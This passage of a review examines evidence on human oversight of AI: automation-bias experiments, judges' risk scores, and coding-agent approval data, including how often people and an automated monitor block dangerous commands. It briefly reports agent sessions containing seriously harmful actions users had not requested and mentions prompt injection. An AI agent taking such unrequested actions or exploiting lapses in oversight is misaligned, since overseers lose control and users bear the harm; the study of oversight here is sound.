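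Relins and Birks argue that AI output needs stricter treatment than a colleague's work, which managers have always approved without repeating. They say the quality of a colleague's reasoning is some guide to the quality of the conclusion, whereas a language model writes fluently whether or not it is right. They cite experiments with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, in which techniques that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a superior can sensibly approve advice without checking it only if she has good grounds for her estimate of α, and a police force that has never measured how often its AI summaries mislead has no such grounds. Relins and Birks recommend that forces pause operational use until they have evidence for each kind of task. This is reasonable for summaries that inform decisions about someone's safety or liberty,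 but would be excessive for a tool that sorts lost-property reports, where a force can check a few hundred results by hand and learn the error rate within a week.

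## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors

The value of human review depends largely on how many AI errors reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they replace with wrong ones. A bank can seldom measure either for refused loans, but experimenters can, because they usually know which outputs are wrong. They have found that even people with long experience of the task miss many errors.

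### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In the best-known experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 suggestions were wrong.

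| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All participants had full authority to choose another rating. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

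*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying these percentages to practice, because the system was simulated. Every image also came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 the radiologists would have misread unaided.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later they read the same cases with commercial software that marks suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed. The median reader found 71 per cent of these unaided but only 39 per cent with the software, a fall from ten cancers to five or six.

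The set also included 14 cases without cancer in which the software wrongly marked something. Readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of these with the software, up from 21 per cent without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area unaided. Only two did so with the software on, although it had marked three areas. The software scored all three areas at 35 out of 100 or lower, which may have reassured the readers.

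This was a pilot study, and the software was wrong in nearly half the cases, far more often than in normal screening. Still, the difference between false alarms and missed cancers matters when designing a review. A reader can check the area marked by a false alarm, but she has no reason to look again when the software misses a cancer. Similarly, a loan officer is more likely to question a warning on her screen than to notice that one is missing.

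A good average can hide errors like these. The Radiological Society of North America describes a study in which 12 radiologists read examinations from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, and were more accurate with AI support than without it. That result is compatible with such errors, because a system that is usually right can improve results overall while making its users less accurate in the cases it gets wrong. A hospital that measured only average accuracy would miss this harm, so it should also measure users' accuracy in those cases.

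### When two are worse than one

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

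People working with AI outperformed people working without it by 0.64, but scored 0.23 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The loss was 0.27 for decisions, where people chose among fixed options. Tasks such as writing text or making images showed an average gain of 0.19, though this could have been due to chance.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In one experiment, an AI system identified fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, while people reached 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the system's advice. On a bird identification task in the same experiment, the AI was again 73 per cent accurate, but people reached 81 per cent alone and 90 per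 cent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.

In more than 95 per cent of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as many oversight clauses require. The findings are therefore relevant to those clauses, but they are dated, because the experiments predate mid-2023. Results also vary widely between experiments, and the average loss disappears when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted. Most experiments used laboratory tasks, whereas a field trial with judges can follow real decisions. The most useful result is that performance depended on relative skill, which an organisation can check before it appoints reviewers.

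### Recruiters and lenders given biased advice

There is often no agreed right answer about whom to hire, whereas a pathologist can establish whether a mammogram showed cancer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that an overseer who protects job candidates' rights has to consider EU discrimination law as well as the provider's statistical measure of fairness. Courts have applied that law case by case, relying more on context and intuition than on statistics. This makes it hard to tell whether an AI system has unduly influenced a particular decision. Experimenters avoid the problem by building a known bias into the advice and checking whether people's choices shift in the same direction.

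The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on human oversight of AI in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. Members of the public first added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay in a game with real money. The professionals then chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their choices had performed.

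Some professionals decided alone. Others received recommendations from a "fair" AI model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told professionals using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These professionals were just as likely to follow their model's recommendations as those using the fair model.

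Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. With the fair model they showed no gender preference, and with the generic model they favoured men. The fair model did not remove bias by nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

Yet even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals were exercising independent judgement, but the AI's bias still influenced their choices as a group, so a high override rate does not prove that reviewers are removing discrimination.

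The stakes were only a few euros, and adding numbers doesn't represent most jobs well. A later American experiment used a more realistic task but less qualified participants. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 528 people online to screen CVs for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four had similar qualifications, and the fifth candidate was clearly unsuitable.

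Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose White and other candidates about equally often. When the simulated AI recommended only one group for well-paid jobs, they favoured that group in about 90 per cent of cases, whichever group it was. With a moderate bias, based partly on tests of real language models, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's recommendations. The advice influenced even people who rated it as poor.

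The experiment may exaggerate how readily a recruiter would accept a bad candidate. The four suitable CVs were so similar that following the AI did not lower the quality of participants' choices, and using it to break a tie was a sensible way to save time. But employers often have several good candidates for a job, and a biased tie-breaker would still exclude one group.

Evidence from working recruiters is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 recruitment jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, an AI system recommended candidates, and the recruiter could consider them or skip straight to a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters working alone produced candidate lists that were fairer to both genders than the AI's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who considered the recommendations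 and then searched for more candidates.

Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers did not assign jobs at random. Recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, partly according to how difficult the job seemed, so the jobs may explain some of the difference. The search screen also hid names, photographs and gender, while the American experiment used names and club memberships to signal race. Perhaps most important, the Danish recruiters could look for candidates the AI had left out, while participants in the other two experiments could only choose among the people on their screen.

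A better recommendation system may not help experienced recruiters. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when given a higher-quality one. Athey and colleagues predicted a similar result in their model of effort.

### Questioning a language model

Many reviewers now judge text from a language model and can ask the model to defend it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether such questioning helps. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model, an older one from OpenAI, was right most of the time but not always. Its direct answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

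Participants first answered unaided, then questioned the model for as long as they liked and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent. Anyone who had accepted the model's direct answers would have scored 75 per cent.

Participants gave the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, or 37.5 per cent. Based on the published figures, they must also have given a wrong answer on about 100 of the 576 questions that it had got right. They caught a fair share of errors but spoiled too many correct answers to break even under the formula for review.

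Even the 72 successes overstate how well people detect errors, because in 20 of them the model supported the right answer during the conversation, after giving the wrong one earlier. Recchia and colleagues credit participants' questioning in 40 cases, about a fifth of the errors. In those cases, participants drew contradictions out of the model, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both.

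A second study let participants check a model's long answers by searching the internet. They became more confident in the answers, even wrong ones. The researchers connect this with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A reviewer who starts from a plausible draft may look for sources that support it, and an employer who records only that she "checked sources" would not know whether she also looked for evidence against it.

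Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from a more hopeful 2022 study, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. The reanalysis found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants did worse when they continued the conversation beyond one turn. Some of the earlier success may have come from participants giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy helps only when people know things the model does not, which is less common with newer models. Newer models also make fewer mistakes, so the share of errors that people catch today could be quite different.

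### Which remedies have worked

Only one of the remedies that organisations usually consider, a particular kind of explanation, clearly reduced the influence of wrong advice in these experiments. The evidence for it comes from six radiologists.

*Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* reports an experiment in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, with AI, and with AI plus a heatmap of the areas behind its output. The researchers deliberately made some of the AI's recommendations wrong. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, when radiologists saw a wrong recommendation first, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1 per cent). Heatmaps cut that rate by about half. The least experienced readers benefited most, with their rate falling from 41.7 to 20 per cent, but the article adds that wrong advice still misled readers in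 about one in five manipulated cases.

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations across their much larger set of experiments. The results may differ because a heatmap points to a place the radiologist can inspect for herself. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the explanation listed gender among the reasons for an applicant's grade, and the professionals still shifted towards men. The explanation showed them why the AI had given a grade but gave them no new evidence about the applicant. For a loan officer, a link to the payslip behind an income figure would probably help more than a list of factors and weights.

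Deciding before seeing the AI's answer did little to stop people from adopting its errors. When the six radiologists made their own assessment first, they abandoned a correct assessment for the AI's wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 cases (33.9 per cent), only four fewer than when they saw the recommendation first. Recchia and colleagues' participants also answered unaided before talking to the model, but still moved towards its wrong answers. Recording an initial judgement still shows an auditor when a reviewer changed her mind, but it should not count as protection against automation bias.

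Confidence scores had no significant effect in the meta-analysis either. RSNA reports that Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, but his experiment did not test this. Such scores are limited in screening because a score on a marked area cannot help a reader find a cancer that the software has not marked.

Showing people arguments for both answers had mixed results. Half of Recchia and colleagues' participants read an argument from the model for each option before they began their questioning. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, and generally moved less towards its answer. Their overall accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for those who saw no arguments, but the study found no reliable overall benefit. Opposing arguments seem to make people more sceptical without making them much better at telling good answers from bad. That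 could be worthwhile where a missed error does far more harm than an unnecessary correction.

There is little evidence on whether training helps. Wilson, Sim and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before screening CVs. The test is a timed sorting task that measures how readily people connect, for example, a racial group with high status, and employers sometimes use it in bias training. Participants who took it first chose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job up to 13 per cent more often, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. Recchia and colleagues gave all participants advice on cross-examining the model, and they still did worse than the model alone. The Joint Research Centre's warning about discrimination did not make people less likely to follow the biased AI.

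The EDPS recommends training that shows people the particular mistakes a system tends to make, but none of these three interventions did this. In follow-up interviews, professionals from the Joint Research Centre's study asked for guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. An employer can provide both the guidance and the feedback, but would have to test whether they help.

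X-ray screening staff already face seeded errors in their work, but these experiments did not test whether seeding makes reviewers more attentive. None compared reviewers who knew that errors were being planted with reviewers who did not. Even if seeding did not improve attention, employers could still use it to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

No experiment has fairly tested accountability either. Dratsch recommended making users feel responsible for their decisions. Recchia and colleagues came nearest to testing this by offering a £6 bonus, which made no difference. But participants could earn it only if the model they had questioned became at least ten percentage points more accurate by imitating their questioning, and nobody earned it. This is very different from requiring a loan officer to explain her decision to a colleague who has read the same file. Until someone tests that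 arrangement, employers have little basis for assuming that making reviewers answerable will make them more accurate.

### When the AI is better than the professional

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study, published in *Science*, in which the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was more accurate than generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 per cent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent. The study did not test what happens when a physician can override the AI.

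A physician's review therefore does not necessarily make the diagnoses worse. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and she corrects 40 per cent of its 20 errors, she gains eight correct diagnoses. Her review then lowers accuracy only if she changes more than eight of the AI's 80 correct diagnoses, or one in ten. A physician who gets fewer than half of such cases right on her own would need to be very selective about when she disagrees with the AI.

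The earlier experiments give reason to doubt that a physician overseeing the AI would improve its results. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI that was better than they were did worse on average than the AI alone, and Recchia and colleagues' participants changed more than one in six correct answers. However, neither study tested physicians overseeing a system as good as Microsoft's, so a hospital would have to run that experiment itself.

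A hospital should ask what information a physician has that the system lacks. She may notice that a patient is confused or has misunderstood a question, or know that he stopped taking his tablets. These are reasons to reconsider a diagnosis, but a general feeling that it looks wrong is weaker evidence when the system is usually right. The hospital could ask her to state the new information whenever she overrides the system. It could also divide the work so that she examines the patient and explains the choices while the system proposes the diagnosis. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided tasks in advance, and the average gain was too uncertain to rely on.

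Where a law or a company policy requires the physician to decide, she should still have access to the AI. In the meta-analysis, the AI improved people's performance most, by 0.74, when it was better than they were unaided. In such cases, her decisions may still be somewhat less accurate than the AI's alone, and if the hospital accepts that loss for reasons such as dignity or accountability, patients should know about it.

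### Is oversight at fault, or its design?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 policies and drew a more radical conclusion from research of this kind, arguing that the policies rely on an ability people do not have. People struggle to judge the quality of algorithmic advice, tend to defer to it in some cases and wrongly override it in others, and do not reliably improve with explanations or training. The journal version appeared in 2022, before most of the experiments described here.

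His second claim is that a policy requiring oversight gives false reassurance if the oversight does not work. An agency can defend a flawed or controversial algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. The policy then makes it easier to adopt the bad systems it was meant to prevent.

Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan through a democratic process.

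Others reply that badly designed oversight explains the failures. The EDPS agrees that adding a person is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes on its own, but says this is often because of poor implementation or a lack of control over the system. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can fail easily and introduce errors of its own. They distinguish three increasingly demanding aims: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results together than the person or the AI could alone. An arrangement may achieve the first aim but not the third. Faas and colleagues add that research on oversight has paid little attention to motivation. They want designers to consider whether the work is stimulating and manageable, as well as whether the screen is clear.

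The experiments support part of this reply. Heatmaps halved one kind of error, and Danish recruiters who could search for themselves produced fairer lists than the AI. People also improved on the AI's results when they were better than it at the task. Green's claim that people cannot perform the oversight expected of them is therefore too general. But no design came close to eliminating automation bias, and several popular remedies had no measurable effect.

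If defenders of this reply count every failure as evidence of poor design, no experiment could ever show that oversight is unsuitable for a task. They need to specify a design in advance, state how many errors reviewers should catch with it, and accept the result. Gaube and colleagues' definition allows for such a test because its measure of oversight is how far it reduces harm. Microsoft's Goal A5 already requires a similar evaluation before release.

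The two sides are closer on this point than they appear, because Green also asks for evidence about the particular form of oversight. They differ over what should happen when that evidence is missing. Someone who blames poor design might let a bank use its credit model while it improves the officers' screens and training, but Green would have a public agency wait for the evidence. His position is more persuasive where a wrong decision is hard to reverse, since the experiment could otherwise do lasting harm to the people affected. For small loans where applicants can easily appeal, the bank could reasonably start with a limited trial if it measures how many errors its officers catch and is prepared to withdraw the system.

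The experiments cannot settle Green's claim about false reassurance, because they measure how reviewers behave, not why institutions buy AI systems. But they make the reassurance harder to justify, because an organisation that cites its human reviewers as a safeguard can now test them on a few hundred cases with known answers. It therefore has little excuse for not knowing how well they perform.

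## What records and surveys from working organisations show

Unlike researchers running an experiment, working organisations usually don't know which recommendations are wrong, but their reviewers handle real cases and face the consequences. Some of the best evidence from working organisations comes from American courts. Many judges receive a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant, and court records later show whether a released defendant returned to court.

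### A risk score for judges

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the first randomised field trial of such a score took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing after an arrest, the judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond (a signed promise to return) or demand cash bail. The judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for some of these hearings.

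*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes how the trial worked. The PSA rates the risks that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime, each on a six-point scale, and separately flags a risk of new violence. Most of its nine factors come from the defendant's criminal history. Age is also included, but race and gender are not. The scores come with a recommendation, which the judge may accept, modify or ignore. A court clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the number determined whether the judge saw the PSA. Prosecutors did not know the numbers in advance, so they could not influence whether the judge saw the PSA in a particular case.

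The trial covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these judges' error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. This held for both false negatives (release without cash bail for someone who then reoffended) and false positives (cash bail for someone who would not have reoffended), and across gender and race.

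Much of the 70 per cent agreement between judges' decisions and the recommendations would have occurred even if the judges had not seen them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the trial, also compares recommendations with decisions in cases where the judge never saw the PSA. In 54.1 per cent of those cases, the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge chose one. Including cases where both the recommendation and the decision were cash bail would raise total agreement further. An employer whose staff agree with an AI system 70 per cent of the time can't tell how much of that agreement is due to the system's influence without a similar comparison group. The recruitment company could get one from the applications whose scores it withholds.

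The judges seem to have kept real authority over release, since giving them the PSA changed their decisions so little. Their reluctance to follow it may also have been sensible. When the PSA and the judges disagreed, the PSA tended to be harsher. In 20.7 per cent of the cases where the judge was not given the PSA, the judge chose a signature bond although the PSA recommendation was cash bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report an estimate that the PSA alone would have made more mistakes than the judges, with more unnecessary cash bail. This had to be estimated because the PSA decided no cases by itself.

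The score may have had an effect despite the null result. If each group had about 945 cases and the outcome occurred in about 30 per cent of them, the trial could easily have missed a difference of three or four percentage points. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) adds that the 2020 analysis covers only one judge, whose habits may not be typical. A second randomised trial, in Utah, should help. Its researchers recorded all the information judges had when they decided, and *Triage Score* (2026) uses it to estimate how judges alone, judges with the PSA and the PSA alone would each perform.

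### Good and bad overrides

Most studies of judges' overrides are observational, which makes them harder to interpret. A court cannot observe whether someone it jailed would have reoffended if released, just as a bank cannot observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Judges may also consider more than risk. A judge who imposes a longer sentence than a tool recommends may agree with its prediction but think the crime deserves more punishment.

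Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac of a tool that Virginia introduced in 2003. The tool recommended low-risk offenders for diversion from prison, and judges often disregarded it. When they departed from its recommendations, they were more lenient towards some offenders, depending on age, marital status and employment, but Black offenders tended to receive longer sentences. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that always following the tool would have led to less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending. The estimate assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, which may be wrong if judges noticed something that the tool did not take into account.

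In a 2025 study, Angelova and colleagues compared 62 American judges, relying on the courts' random assignment of cases. Some judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct before trial. Both groups used information from the case file that the algorithm lacked, but only the first group chose information that was useful. A bank that logs its officers' reasons for overriding a credit model could test those reasons in the same way, at least for the loans it grants.

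Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the field evidence does not suggest over-reliance. In Virginia, the tool's influence fell over time, whereas automation bias should have made it persist or grow. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which radiologists and recruiters followed wrong advice, but judges are unusual reviewers. They hear the defendant and the lawyers, they have no quota for agreeing with the PSA, and they have good reason to doubt the tools. One review of six pretrial tools scored them between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A loan officer who sees only a highly accurate score has less reason to doubt it and less information with which to challenge it.

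A more accurate tool might also be worth following more often. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a machine-learning system made pretrial decisions itself. It could have cut the rate of misconduct, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per cent. The simulation replaced the judge's decision, so it did not test what would happen if judges only received the system's advice. The trial in Dane County suggests the difference could be large.

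Child welfare workers have used their authority better than many participants in experiments. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what these workers did when a risk score was wrong. The score was calculated from hundreds of items in county records, and guidelines strongly encouraged workers to investigate the highest-scoring cases. A technical fault had distorted some scores, so the researchers could compare the score workers saw with the correct one. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

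The workers could do this partly because they had heard the call and could open the records behind the score. *The State of AI Ethics Report* (October 2020) notes that they drew on their experience and outside information to investigate even cases with low scores. However, a worker may notice a miscalculated score because it contradicts facts she can see, while a flaw in the tool's design, such as treating poverty as a sign of neglect, would be much harder for her to detect. The comparison also did not test whether resisting wrong scores made children safer.

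In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Among managers with similar applicants, those who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with employees who left sooner. On average, the managers' exceptions seem to have reflected bias or error more than useful knowledge. Some exceptions may still have been wise, and length of service is an incomplete measure of a good employee.

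The child welfare workers and the hiring managers both overrode a system, and only the outcomes reveal the difference. A higher override rate can even go with worse decisions. Suppose 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong:

- Office A overrides 5, all of them wrong, so 5 errors remain.
- Office B overrides 30, including all 10 wrong ones, so it creates 20 new errors.

Office B overrides six times as often and catches every one of the system's errors, but ends up with four times as many mistakes.

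### What people approve when an agent asks

Developers who work with AI agents make approval decisions far more often than judges do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked for permission before running a command, unless the user had changed its settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* discusses an earlier figure of 93 per cent, though the two figures may cover different users and periods.

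Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Responses to plans are more informative. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so developers evidently do read and disagree with some of what the agent shows them. A plan appears once, before the work begins, and concerns choices the developer cares about, whereas permission requests can interrupt the same developer dozens or hundreds of times during a project. Some plans may have been rejected only over taste or detail, so the 39 per cent is not a rate of caught errors either.

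Many users have given up case-by-case approval. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run certain commands without asking. Nearly all these rules were very broad. About 5 per cent of users allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed the agent to run programs in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These users exercised their formal authority once, in a settings file, and had little control over individual commands afterwards.

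Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product. In August 2026 it began making "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that seem risky, the default. To compare this with human approval, it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers became less attentive as they worked, and the share they blocked fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

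These testers worked on projects set up for the study and had nothing to lose if the command ran, so a developer with her own files at stake might be more careful. The danger was also rare, with one bad command per session, but approval requests are meant to catch rare dangers. The decline within a session is hard to explain by low stakes alone.

In these results, distracted people also added little to a good automated check. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands and the testers blocked only six of those, so using both checks would still have let 110 through. Willison accepts that constant confirmation does not keep people safe, but points out that auto mode missed 11 per cent of cases. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an agent in a web page or document it reads. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live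 systems.

Evidence from real use is consistent with this, but weaker. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so those who turned on auto mode may have been doing different work or giving clearer instructions.

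How often users require approval also changes with experience. An earlier study of usage, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Anthropic sees this as trust building steadily, but acknowledges that some users may just be changing a default they never liked. Those who reached 750 sessions had also chosen to keep using the product, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

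Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Brightmoor (2026), in *The Data Is In, and It's Weird*, puts their interruption rate at about 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for new users, and sees a way of working that is neither delegation nor control. In the usual terms, these users had moved from in the loop to on the loop. Part of the increase may arise because users who have switched off permission requests can no longer refuse one and have to interrupt instead. The higher rate does show that some people continue to watch, but, like an override rate, it does not show whether they interrupt at the right moments or what they miss in between.

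### Code review when AI writes the code

A developer can stop an agent while it works, but most companies also rely on a colleague to read a proposed change before it joins the shared code. AI generated 25 per cent of Google's new code in October 2024 and 75 per cent by 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google says its developers review all of the AI-generated code. That review may be the first time anyone reads some of it closely.

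Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, analysed more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams in June 2025. Dubach reports the results in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21 per cent more tasks and merged 98 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes). Their average pull request was 154 per cent larger, review time was 91 per cent higher, and there were 9 per cent more bugs.

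Together, those figures imply that heavy users of AI merged about five times as much changed code. If the 91 per cent refers to the time spent on each pull request, reviewers gave each changed line about a quarter less time than before. The real reduction could be greater, because review time in such data often includes the hours before anybody opens the request. Teams that adopt AI heavily may also differ from others in other respects, so AI may not have caused the whole increase. The figures fit the queueing model, in which AI speeds up drafting and the drafts then wait for a person.

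Dubach also quotes the chief executive of Cursor, an AI coding tool company, as saying that code review looks the same for most teams as it did three years earlier. Cursor then bought a code review company. *Balancing AI tensions*, from Google's software delivery research programme DORA, describes a "verification tax", meaning that developers often spend the time they save writing code on auditing it. Google sells AI coding tools, so DORA has no obvious interest in exaggerating how much time auditing takes.

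The Faros data come from mid-2025, before agents could do many of the tasks they do now. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). Google's safety report on its latest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), likewise concludes that AI is automating some components of the company's AI research but "humans remain involved".

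The 88 per cent measures how much work AI cannot yet do alone, and organisations should not read it as a measure of oversight. An engineer who corrects an agent's design three times and one who tells it to try again both count as steering it. The figure also does not show whether anyone reviewed the other 12 per cent before they took effect. As agents improve, the share that needs human help will probably fall, and companies will have to decide deliberately which changes a person should still examine. Until now, people have been involved in some changes because the agents could not complete them alone.

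### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell and colleagues argued in August 2026 that agents weaken the abilities people need to oversee them. In their account, a user who delegates more work has fewer chances to look for evidence, question a result or practise the underlying task. She then loses track of what the agent is doing, finds its work harder to judge and therefore approves more of it. They describe this as oversight degrading the overseer, and extend Bainbridge's irony from process plants to office work.

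Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, which uses other people's research to support a view. Its best-supported part concerns how people behave while overseeing agents. The paper cites a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct once it had passed its tests. Some also relied too much on the agent when working in an unfamiliar programming language. Other research cited in the paper found that people took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy.

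This fits the data from Claude Code and shows a weakness in its more encouraging figure, the 39 per cent of plans that users reject. Those users may examine plans carefully, but if they then assume that the agent will keep to the approved plan, they won't notice when it does something else. This is another reason to have software compare an agent's actions with its approved plan.

The evidence that using agents erodes skill over time is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on skill loss with other forms of automation, and an early finding that people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. But writing an essay with a model is different from overseeing an agent, and weaker connectivity during a task may only mean that the task was easier. Accounts from developers who feel like babysitters for their tools show that the work can be dull,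 which can affect vigilance, but they don't show that developers have lost ability. Testing the same developers without AI, before and after a year of working with agents, would provide stronger evidence.

Developers often train AI models on human feedback, including people's reactions to the models' output. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired users approve bad work, this training could teach later models to produce more of the kind of work that tired users approve. This is plausible, since in other studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite, users preferred and trusted models that flattered them. No one knows how far workplace approvals have influenced any model in this way.

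The usage data suggest that some people choose to leave the loop rather than being pushed out by agents. A user who writes a rule to allow every command has made that choice, though constant interruptions gave her a reason. Interruptions also increase among experienced users, which suggests that some of them replace one form of oversight with another. Mitchell and colleagues would put much of the responsibility on developers and employers. They propose deliberate pauses in an agent's work, rotation of overseers, training to recognise fatigue, and practice that preserves skill in the task itself. These measures are cheap enough to try even if the long-term loss of skill proves smaller than they fear, but an employer would still need to measure whether its reviewers catch more errors afterwards.

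### What practitioners report

Unlike logs, interviews can reveal what organisations plan. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners, conducted in March and April 2026 by researchers from four universities in Sweden, Italy and the United States. Many of the practitioners expected people to move from approving AI's work to monitoring it.

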